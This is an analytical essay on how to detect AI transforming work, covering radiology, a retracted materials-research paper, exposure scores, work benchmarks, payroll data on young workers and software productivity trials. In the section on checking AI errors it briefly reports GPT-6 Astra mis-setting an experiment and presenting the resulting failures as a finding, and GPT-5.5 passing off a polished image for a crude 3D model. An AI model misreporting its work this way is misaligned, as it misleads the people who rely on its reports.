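Demand is easier to see. The American population is ageing and cancer rates are rising, and Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026) reports that the workforce can't keep up with the scans doctors order. AI may add to the workload. A December 2025 Financial Times article, excerpted on Slashdot, says the tools increase the volume of imaging and create oversight tasks.

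High demand for scans could hide a transformation. With 10% more radiologists than in 2016 working the same hours, labour per scan would have halved only if they were reading 120% more scans. That seems unlikely, because Issue Number One finds that productivity gains have been slow to appear. Andrew Moriarity, a radiologist it interviewed, compares medical AI to the self-driving cars of about 2010, which needed twice as many people as a normal car. A regular count of radiologists' hours per finished report would show whether labour per scan has fallen that far.

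This false alarm could have done real harm. If hospitals had stopped training radiologists in 2016, today's shortage would be far worse.

### A false alarm from bad data

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper about 1,018 researchers at an unnamed American company. It described a randomised trial of an AI tool for inventing materials. Researchers with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more prototypes.

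The paper looked like better evidence than almost anything else available, but no outsider had checked its data. It reported output as well as time saved, with a baseline and a comparison group, in a real workplace. In May 2025 MIT announced, in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", and asked for the paper's withdrawal. MIT's review is confidential, so the public doesn't know whether any such trial took place.

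By then many people had relied on the paper. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists The Economist, The Wall Street Journal, the European Central Bank and the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, among those that cited it. According to *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had used it in a case for general AI by 2030, and academics had cited it dozens of times. Two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, had praised it in the press. They later took concerns about it to the university, and said they were speaking publicly because the paper was affecting "discussions and projections" about AI and science. The Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* (2025) summarised three case studies in March, but only two in the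 version dated 16 May, the day of MIT's announcement.

Some warning signs were visible to anyone who knew the field. The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* notes that very few companies employ so many people to discover materials, and even fewer spread them so evenly across metals, polymers and other unrelated materials. Almost every result was also clear and statistically significant, which is rare in a trial of anything so complicated. One table wrongly marked an estimate of 0.195, with a standard error of 0.105, as significant at the 1% level, although the ratio of the two, 1.86, is too low even for the usual 5% level.

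All those citations amounted to a single piece of evidence. Whether AI helps materials research is as open a question as it was before the paper appeared.

### How far can cases chosen with hindsight guide prediction?

| Case | Earliest signal | Lead time | Misleading signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory electrification | Motors' share of factory power, from 1899 | About 20 years before productivity growth sped up | The same share, since many motors only turned old shafts |
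| Telephone operators | A local exchange's preparations for dial | 2 to 3 years in each city | The national number of operators, still higher in 1930 than in 1920 |
| Cash machines | Fewer tellers per urban branch | None: total teller numbers had not fallen by 2002 | The number of cash machines |
| Radiology | Test results on images, by 2016 | None: no transformation after 10 years | The same test results |
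| Materials research | None | None | A reported 44% gain in discoveries |

We can't calculate hit rates or false-alarm rates from these cases. Historians write about electrification and the telephone because so much changed, and about tellers and radiologists because the outcome was surprising. Nobody has done similar studies of the many machines that drew some excitement and then had a modest effect. The lead times also depend partly on which starting point we choose. AT&T's first dial telephone came thirty years after the invention of automatic switching but only two years after its engineers recommended it, and in 1889 nobody could have known which interval to use.

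The cases are more useful for refuting general rules than for establishing them, because one counterexample can refute a rule such as "employment falls before a job is automated" or "wide use soon raises productivity". They also suggest measuring whether organisations have reorganised their work around the machine.

The telephone study comes closest to the record forecasters need, because it covers thousands of cities, including the majority that did not switch. Only 13% of the cities had dial service by 1940, and a city with twice the population of another was about ten percentage points more likely to have it. An observer in 1917 could have used population to guess where operators would lose their jobs first. To do the same for AI, researchers would need to know when thousands of offices, hospitals or firms reorganised their work around it, and would also need records from those that never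 did.

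## Do ability tests and usage records show which sector will change next?

Forecasters have no records of when workplaces reorganised around AI, so they predict which sector will change next mostly from estimates and tests of what AI can do in each occupation, and from records of who already uses it.

### How researchers score exposure

Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published the best-known exposure scores in *GPTs Are GPTs*, which first circulated in March 2023 and appeared in *Science* in 2024. They took the US government's lists of the tasks in each occupation and had both people and GPT-4 rate whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering its quality. In the version most researchers use, a task scores 1 if an ordinary chatbot would be enough, 0.5 if someone would first have to build extra software around the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's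 score is roughly the average over its tasks. For example, if an occupation has ten tasks, of which four score 1, two score 0.5 and the rest score 0, its exposure is 50%.

The results depend heavily on that extra software. With a simple chatbot alone, 1.8% of jobs had more than half their tasks exposed. When Eloundou and colleagues included software that existed or seemed likely to follow, the share rose to just over 46%. A measure that flags 46% of jobs can't be very informative. Even if 5% of jobs were about to be transformed and the measure flagged all of them, only about 11% of the flagged jobs would be transformed.

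Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *The Iceberg Index*, start from AI products instead of ratings. They matched more than 13,000 AI tools to some 32,000 skills in 923 occupations. A skill counts as automatable if a language model could use an existing tool to perform tasks that need it. The index then weights each skill by its importance and prevalence, and each occupation by its wages. By this measure, AI can technically perform skills worth 11.7% of American wages, or about $1.2 trillion. This figure is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast, because the method assumes that a skill AI has shown in one occupation carries over to the others.

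The same method gives 2.2% when it covers only computing and technology jobs. Chopra and colleagues call this the visible tip of the iceberg and the rest hidden, but both figures estimate what AI could do, not what people use it for. The gap between them mainly reflects how much office work there is outside technology.

### Do exposed occupations adopt AI first?

So far, people have mostly used AI for tasks where the ratings suggested they could. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at the AI company Anthropic, compared Eloundou and colleagues' ratings with records of how people use the company's model Claude. The raters had considered about 97% of the tasks in those records feasible. The ratings were a much poorer guide to how much people used AI. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks,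 but people were using Claude for only 33%.

This test was fairly easy to pass, because almost anyone in 2023 would have guessed that people would use chatbots for code and letters before plumbing. A more useful test would be whether, among office jobs, those with higher scores adopted AI sooner.

Chopra and colleagues tested their index by ranking US states twice, once by the exposure of their technology jobs and once by their use of Claude. They divided each ranking into three groups, and 69% of states fell into the same group both times. Random sorting into three equal groups would produce about 33%, so the agreement is more than chance would explain. Exposure was ahead of use in 18% of states, and use was ahead of exposure in 13%. They take this difference as support for calling the index a leading indicator, but it amounts to about nine states against six or seven, which could easily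 be chance. To show that exposure leads use, they would have to check a year later whether use had risen in those nine states. The test also left out the administrative and financial work that makes up most of the 11.7%.

Different scores give similar results at the extremes but differ more in between. For instance, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's trainability index differs from exposure scores for power plant operators and musicians. Results also depend on which occupations are counted. Tennessee scores 1.3% when Chopra and colleagues count only technology jobs and 11.6% on their wider index, which places Delaware and South Dakota ahead of California. A government deciding where to retrain workers could easily pick different places depending on which of these two rankings it used.

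### Tests built from real work

Exposure scores rate descriptions of tasks. Since 2025, researchers have also given AI the work itself.

OpenAI's GDPval test covers mostly digital occupations in nine sectors. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, and other professionals compare the AI's result with a human's without knowing which is which. One task, described in Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, is to write a formal report for a police chief on buying new rifles. A later version of the test, GDPval-AA, compares models only with each other. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, a 2026 newsletter, reports a GDPval-AA rating of 1861 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but this rating doesn't measure how often a professional would do better than the model.

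The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests AI on whole freelance projects. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it includes 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, data analysis and video animation. The projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, about 25 hours each, and are worth more than $140,000 in total. Human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the AI's version.

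The best score was 2.5% when the test came out in October 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of that rise came from a better setup, in which agents could work for up to 24 hours with more than 30 professional programs and a second agent criticised their drafts. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) says that in November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

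In an October trial, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against the requirements they would set for a colleague. The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of those pieces if a person had submitted them.

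A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported average scores of 82% for Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of general ability. None of the six models in this round met the standard for an employee on any task, but two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre.

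| Test | What the score measures | Earlier best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Share of blind comparisons in which AI matches or beats a professional | 47.6% (September 2025) | 83% (March 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Share of projects a client would accept | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| Epoch AI's trial | Share of an employee's requirements met | 65% (October 2026) | 82% (November 2026) |

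Models have passed none of the tasks in Epoch's trial, partly because of how Epoch chooses them. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI has mastered, models could continue to fail every task in the trial while AI takes over more of the work. The number of tasks Epoch has removed would be a better early sign than the average score.

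### Why high scores can leave workers in place

If a task has ten requirements that must all be met, an AI that meets each one 82% of the time gets the whole task right only 14% of the time, assuming its errors are independent. At 90% per requirement it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 98% it succeeds 82% of the time. An average score can therefore rise for years with little effect on finished work before a few more points make a large difference. Real errors tend to cluster, which makes the jump less sharp, but such jumps are still a good reason to distrust straight-line forecasts from average scores.

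Someone also has to find the errors AI makes. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment for Epoch, it set the length limit for the tested models' answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A colleague would have had to check the experiment's setup to notice the mistake, since the written conclusion might have seemed plausible.

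AI can't yet do this checking reliably. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it on older models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the file in the right program to catch that. The automated judge's scores would have caused a false alarm if taken at face value, but it ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could still help to track progress.

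The time needed to check AI work sets a rough threshold for how often that work must be acceptable to transform a sector. Suppose that checking a freelance project takes a tenth as long as doing it, and that a person redoes every failed project from scratch. If clients would accept 2.5% of the AI's work, using it increases labour by 7.5%. At 41.3%, labour falls by about 31%. Labour halves only when the acceptance rate reaches 60%. Repairing a failed project may be much quicker than starting again, in which case a lower rate would be enough.

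Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, so at a 15.8% success rate each acceptable project could have cost as much as $950 in AI use. The freelance projects were worth about $600 on average. At a 41.3% success rate and the same budget, the maximum would be around $360, which is less than the freelancer's price but doesn't include the cost of checking the work.

Freelance projects are also easier to hand over to an AI than most jobs, because the client has already written down what is needed. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most experts at intellectual work on a computer, but that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs. A test made of self-contained projects doesn't measure how well an AI would cope with a client who keeps changing the brief.

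### Surveys, logs and spending

The US Census Bureau uses its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to ask a large sample of firms every two weeks whether they use AI. The question at first covered only AI used in producing goods or services, and the share of firms that said yes rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to nearly 10% in August 2025. In late 2025 the bureau widened the question to any business function, and within weeks the share rose to about 17%, which could be mistaken for a boom in adoption.

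Spending records gave a much higher figure. In autumn 2025 the company-card provider Ramp found that around 45% of its American business customers paid for AI. Ramp's customers probably adopt new software sooner than most firms, and Ramp counted any firm with even a single subscription. The Census question at the time was also narrower, so a firm that used AI for its emails might still answer no. The two figures therefore don't really contradict each other, but neither measures how much of the work AI does.

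The Adoption Monitor, part of Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), collects results from several surveys. Self-reported use at work has mostly risen, though some recent workplace surveys show a fall. The monitor also includes a survey of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about their plans for the next three years. The firms expect to use more AI of every kind except text generation, and the gap between current and expected use is relatively large for robotics and autonomous vehicles. Few other measures of use point to a sector that hasn't yet changed much. But firms don't always carry out their plans, so it would be worth checking in 2029 how many of these firms did.

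Usage logs avoid some of the problems with asking people. The Anthropic Economic Index matches samples of Claude conversations to the government's lists of job tasks. It then classifies the conversations as automation, where the user hands Claude a task to complete, or augmentation, where the two work on it together. A programmer who tells Claude to fix a bug and accepts the result is automating, while one who asks why the code fails and then tries several ideas with Claude is augmenting.

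The distinction between automation and augmentation seems worth keeping, because the Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds that young workers' employment has been weaker in occupations where more of the AI use is automation, and finds no such pattern for augmentation. But chat logs alone can miss much of the automation. In September 2025, Anthropic classed about half of the conversations in its chat app as automation, compared with 77% of the use by businesses that had built Claude into their own software. Logs also don't show whether the user threw the result away, or whether anyone would have done the task without AI.

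Anthropic's study of its own staff shows that AI use can grow much faster than results. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Anthropic employees' agents were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. In interactive sessions, however, the agents spent 80% of the time waiting for a person to reply. If human attention is the bottleneck, a company could double its agents' hours without getting much more work done.

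Spending is easier to compare across AI companies than logs are, but prices keep changing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces a lower price than the previous versions had, so a customer could use the new model more and pay less. Larger budgets can also mean more human work, which a forecaster who saw only spending might mistake for automation. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a freelancing study conducted with the marketplace Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours.

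### What each measure can predict, and how far ahead

Exposure scores have the longest demonstrated lead time, but for predicting where people will use AI, not which sectors it will transform. Ratings from early 2023 identified the kinds of task people were using AI for three years later. The scores flag so many jobs that they are better for ruling sectors out than for choosing the next one. A sector where hardly any tasks score above zero probably won't be next unless robots improve quickly.

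Tests of finished work give a signal closer to the transformation itself. In the example above, transformation became technically possible at an acceptance rate of 60%, and the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about 13 months. At a similar pace, such a test might give only months of warning that AI could halve the labour in some kind of project. Firms would still have to reorganise around it, which could take years. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. If clients would reject nearly everything AI produces in a field, that field is unlikely to be transformed within the next few months. A high score tells us less about timing because a job can survive long after AI does well on tests, as radiology shows.

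Sectors with longer tasks won't necessarily change later. Some forecasters measure AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, which works well in programming. But on the Remote Labor Index, success doesn't fall as projects get longer. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, yet they struggle to transcribe music or playtest a real-time game.

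Surveys of adoption mostly describe the present. A rising share of automation in one sector, seen in the logs of several AI companies, would be stronger evidence of coming change, because people tend to delegate work once they trust the results. Nobody has yet measured how long such a rise would precede a halving of labour. I would guess no more than a year or two, since delegation is already part of the change.

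The existing tests are also too small to compare sectors. The Remote Labor Index has about ten projects per field. If an AI succeeds at four of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 12% to 74%. GDPval has 30 tasks per occupation, and 15 successes would give a range of about 31% to 69%. With 400 tasks from a single occupation, the margin of error would shrink to about five percentage points either way, enough to tell whether that occupation was approaching the threshold. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. Their own test covers 11 fields where they expect AI to matter most, such as chip design and law. That suits comparisons of the newest models, but the test can't detect unexpected progress in government or real estate, which it leaves out.

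## Does hiring show that AI is replacing workers before total employment does?

Hiring and payroll records cover millions of people, so they let researchers compare occupations in far more detail than today's ability tests do. In the United States, employment of workers in their early twenties has fallen in the jobs most exposed to AI, while total employment in those jobs has kept growing. Economists disagree about how much of the decline is due to AI.

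### Why entry-level hiring could change first

Hiring reacts more sharply than headcount because far fewer people start a job each year than already have one. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers, and each year 150 leave and employers replace them. If AI lets employers manage with 950 workers, they need to hire only 100 people that year. Without laying anyone off, they reduce headcount by 5% and hiring by a third.

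A hiring slowdown affects young workers most. Everyone aged 22 to 25 leaves that age group within four years, so the number employed in the group falls quickly once employers stop hiring into it.

Junior work may also be easier for AI to do. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) suggests that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, more readily than tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge. Occupations that rely heavily on it have had slower entry-level growth, although the link is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation.

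Freelance work and vacancies should react sooner still. A client who is happy with an AI translation need not hire a translator for the next job, and an employer can withdraw an advertisement in a day. But both signals are noisy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that AI may lead employers to advertise more jobs that they are less determined to fill. Freelance spending is also hard to interpret, because clients might commission fewer simple jobs while paying more for complicated ones.

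### What American payrolls show

The payroll company ADP serves firms that together employ more than 26 million American workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues kept only the firms in its records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which left between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by Eloundou and colleagues' AI exposure scores and tracked employment by age within each group.

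The Stanford Digital Economy Lab and ADP's research arm now update the main results every month. Their sample for the five years to April 2026 covers 25,000 firms and more than 730 occupations. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 3.8% a year in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by 2.0% a year in the least exposed fifth.

Over the 41 months to April 2026, those rates add up to a fall of about 12.4% in young employment in the most exposed jobs and a rise of about 7.0% in the least exposed. Young employment in the most exposed jobs was therefore about 18% lower than if it had kept pace with the least exposed (87.6 divided by 107 is 0.82).

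Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar result in broader groups. By June 2026, employment of young workers had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three, a relative shortfall of 19%, up from 15% a year earlier. But employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%.

The shortfall comes from reduced hiring. Since 2022, young workers in exposed jobs have become less likely to leave or lose them, but employers have cut hiring even more. Base pay has changed little by comparison, though the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

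This shortfall has little effect on total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4% of the sample in November 2022, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups. Even if AI caused the entire shortfall, and nobody affected found another job in the sample, total employment would be only about 0.9% lower, and it grew by about 6% over the same period. That may be why the Budget Lab at Yale, whose work the Stanford Digital Economy Lab summarises, found little relationship between AI exposure and total employment in the government's monthly household survey. The Yale result is good evidence against mass displacement but provides little evidence about entry-level jobs.

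Individual occupations show the same split by age. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, employment of software developers has fallen a lot at ages 22 to 25 and slightly in the next-youngest groups, but has grown among older developers. Customer service representatives show a similar pattern, with declines up to age 30. Among home health aides, however, whose work AI can barely do, the youngest group has grown fastest. The developers' decline doesn't explain the overall shortfall, which is almost unchanged when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations.

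The employment gap between young workers in highly exposed jobs and those in the least exposed jobs may now be widening more slowly. Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard* that young workers' employment in highly exposed jobs has been lower than a year earlier in every month since October 2023. In July 2026 it was down 3% from a year earlier, while their employment in the least exposed jobs was flat. The gap therefore grew by about three percentage points over that year, compared with an average of nearly six a year since ChatGPT's release.

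Among workers aged 26 to 30, the gap grew by nearly four points, as employment fell 2.1% in exposed jobs and rose 1.8% in the least exposed. AI may have begun to replace more experienced people. Or the workers whom employers didn't hire in 2023 and 2024 may have grown older, in which case the gap will keep moving into older age groups without any new effect of AI.

### Other explanations for the decline

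Some of the decline in AI-exposed jobs started too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment insurance claims to estimate the risk of unemployment in each occupation. The risk is usually 20% to 80% lower in exposed occupations than in unexposed ones, but this gap began to shrink in early 2022 and has disappeared in some quarters since 2023. A Brookings review, which calls the research so far inconclusive, also cites evidence that job advertisements in exposed occupations began to decline in 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

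Interest rates are an obvious possible explanation, since the US Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022. When Frank and colleagues allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates, ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more. But unemployment claims mostly miss graduates who never got a first job, the people AI is most likely to have affected. Frank and colleagues therefore also examined more than ten million LinkedIn profiles and found that graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates. These gaps also opened before ChatGPT's release.

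Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap among young workers kept widening after interest rates peaked and then fell. Jobs that depend heavily on interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. But their measure of that dependence predates 2020 and may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. A long period of low interest rates and rising AI use would separate the effects of AI from those of interest rates, as would payroll records from countries whose central banks changed rates at different times.

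Employers may also have hired too many people during the pandemic. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall brought the gap roughly back to its 2018–19 level by November 2022, but the other 17 need a different explanation. Researchers could test for a delayed correction by checking whether the firms that hired most in 2020 and 2021 have cut back most since.

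Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that it makes junior staff harder to supervise and slows their learning, which makes experienced recruits more attractive. The study covers 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When each is modelled alone, a two-standard-deviation increase in exposure to either remote work or AI predicts a drop of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When both are in the same model, the remote-work effect remains and the AI effect shrinks sharply, often becoming indistinguishable from zero.

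The two kinds of exposure mostly affect the same occupations, with a rank correlation of 0.77, so it is hard for any statistical method to tell them apart. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the same measure of remote work on their payroll data and found that AI exposure still mattered:

| Other differences between occupations taken into account | Shortfall in young employment, most exposed fifth relative to least exposed (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
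|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 11 to 25 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 | 10 to 26 |
| Remote work | 15 | 6 to 24 |
| Share of college graduates | 9 | −1 to 19 |
| All three | 8 | −3 to 19 |

The disagreement about remote work probably comes from the data, since one team used payrolls and the other used online profiles and advertisements. A useful test would compare firms that use AI but require office attendance with remote firms that forbid AI. Lambert and Schindler did half of this comparison and found that, among firms with a similar mix of occupations, those that advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors. Remote work and AI may also reinforce each other. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that the pandemic split junior office jobs into routine tasks that a machine could read, which would make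 both explanations partly right.

Controlling for education reduces the estimate most, to about half. The pandemic disrupted schooling, so recent graduates may be less well prepared than earlier ones, and graduates tend to work in exposed jobs. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, controlling for education also removes part of AI's effect. Hiring records that include test scores would help separate these explanations. If hiring of graduates with the same scores has fallen only in exposed jobs, their preparation can't be the reason.

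### False alarms from earlier recessions

A general hiring slowdown could produce a similar pattern without AI, because people who haven't started a career depend most on new hiring. The 2026 paper *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* lists this argument among the objections to the payroll study. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap both in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21.

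Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether young workers in exposed industries had also fallen behind before generative AI existed. They applied today's exposure scores to American industries during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, and compared how young and older workers had fared in exposed industries and in the rest. By the end of 2025, young workers in exposed industries had lost about 16% relative to older workers there. They had lost about 15% after the 2001 recession and about 18% after the 2008–09 recession.

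An alarm set at a 15% relative loss would therefore have gone off twice this century for reasons unrelated to AI. Both times, employment in exposed jobs also fell for older workers, whereas this time it seems to have held steady or grown slightly for them. The recent loss is also larger than usual outside recessions. Data on output would distinguish automation from a recession more clearly. In a recession, firms hire less because they sell less, but if AI is replacing labour, hiring can fall while output holds up or rises.

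Government survey data also cast doubt on the size of the effect. In the American Community Survey, a large annual household survey, employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell only 2.2 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth by 2024, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll sample. The payroll sample includes few small firms and none founded since 2021, so some of the missing jobs may have moved to companies outside it. Changes in how the household survey weights its responses explain another part of the difference.

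The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, where they show gaps of 21 and 23 points. They disagree most in education, health and public administration. An AI effect is therefore much more credible in the first group of sectors than in the second. The best check would be frequently updated records of every worker in the country, with ages and occupations.

Unemployment among new graduates hasn't jumped either. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked at June, July and August 2026, when the effect should have been easiest to see. They found no significant rise compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees, even after counting people who want a job but aren't officially unemployed. This suggests that any graduates who missed out on jobs exposed to AI have mostly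 found something else to do, but AI could still be replacing workers in those jobs, because a graduate who fails to become a programmer may take a job in a shop.

### Do firms that adopt AI hire fewer juniors?

All these comparisons rely on estimates of what AI could do in an occupation. A more direct test is whether the firms that use AI are the ones cutting back on hiring.

In Denmark, early-career employment has declined in occupations exposed to AI, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that didn't. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 highly exposed occupations such as accounting, journalism and software development. They linked the answers to government records of jobs, hours and earnings. Their estimates rule out average effects of chatbots on earnings and hours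 larger than 2%.

Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found the opposite in American résumés and job advertisements. They counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for someone to integrate generative AI into its work. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, junior employment fell sharply at adopters compared with other firms, while senior employment hardly changed. Slower hiring accounted for most of the decline, as in the payroll study.

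Both results may be right. A firm that hires someone to build AI into its operations has adopted AI much more fully than one that tells its staff to try a chatbot. Firms that make such hires may also be restructuring for other reasons, and planning for fewer junior jobs as part of that. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that job advertisements reliably show which firms use AI. Their records end in December 2024, before AI agents became good enough to take over long tasks.

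Other evidence is just as mixed. Meng and Chen cite a study in which firms that adopted Copilot, an AI coding tool, hired more entry-level software engineers. In the United States, the decline for exposed young workers has been steepest in the states that use Claude most, but those states may differ in many other ways.

Comparing AI adopters with other firms can also miss part of the effect, because rivals that lose customers to adopters may be the ones that stop hiring. To settle this, researchers would need payroll records that show when each firm began giving particular tasks to AI, along with its output and junior hiring before and after. The ADP data can't provide this because its firms are anonymous.

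What companies say about their own job cuts is weak evidence that AI is replacing workers. As Brookings points out, blaming AI for a hiring freeze makes a chief executive look better than admitting to overhiring.

### Does hiring warn of transformation or confirm it?

Changes in hiring are a good early sign of changes in total employment, almost by arithmetic. If employers keep recruiting a fifth fewer young people than they otherwise would, and don't hire more older ones to compensate, the occupation will still have fewer workers from those cohorts when they reach 30 and 40. Its total employment would then fall below the level it would otherwise have reached, over a decade or more.

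This signal is much weaker as a warning of transformation. The contraction among exposed young workers began more than three years ago, but most of those occupations have clearly not been transformed. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026. If labour per unit of output had halved across that group, its output would have more than doubled. That would have been hard to miss in occupations that made up 38% of the sample, though a small occupation within the group could still have changed that much.

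The start date is also uncertain. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that with the fullest set of controls, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024, and that the earlier declines probably had other causes. Anyone who acted on the first decline, in 2023, might have been right about AI partly by luck.

Hiring may fall before or after AI changes the work, depending on why employers cut it. If they stop recruiting because AI already saves them time, working hours per finished product would have fallen first, and the drop in hiring only confirms the change. If they stop because they expect AI to improve, hiring could fall before the work changes, but it would then be no more reliable a sign than the employers' forecasts.

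Frank and colleagues describe an experiment that provides some evidence against the second explanation. Employers who saw proof of AI's abilities came to think more office work could be automated, but they didn't change their hiring plans to match. They expected higher productivity and new kinds of jobs instead. So a change in hiring is probably more often a sign that AI has already begun to save labour than a sign that it soon will, though the change may still come well before labour per unit has halved.

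AI can also transform a sector without reducing hiring if customers buy enough more when prices fall. Suppose labour makes up 60% of the price of a product, and AI halves the labour needed at almost no cost. If firms pass on the full saving, the price falls by 30%. To keep all its workers, the industry must sell twice as much, so each 10% cut in price has to raise sales by about 23%. If labour made up the whole price, the price would halve, and a rise of about 11% for each 10% cut would be enough. In either case, employment grows if sales rise by more than the required amount.

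We don't know how strongly customers would respond in most exposed sectors. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab acknowledges that exposure scores don't account for demand, and cites a study by Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis that links AI exposure to higher employment across whole sectors in data up to 2024. It is therefore hard to interpret steady employment, such as that of bank tellers for many years and translators now, without counting how much work is finished.

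## In software, does more AI-written code mean more finished software?

In software, researchers can count finished work and most of the steps that lead up to it, because programmers leave detailed records. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a programmer saves each small set of changes as a commit, then bundles commits into a pull request for colleagues to review and merge into the main program. From time to time, the developers publish a new version, called a release. AI has greatly increased the number of commits and pull requests, but the number of releases has grown much less, and total use of new apps has not risen.

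### Does AI make programmers faster?

In early 2025, AI seems to have slowed some experienced programmers down. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers for 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Surveys that ask programmers how much faster AI makes them are therefore weak evidence.

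METR, which evaluates AI systems and ran the first trial, began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new recruits took 4% less, though both confidence intervals include zero.

The true savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. The overall saving is 27.5%, but if the developer withholds those three tasks, the measured saving would be only 5%.

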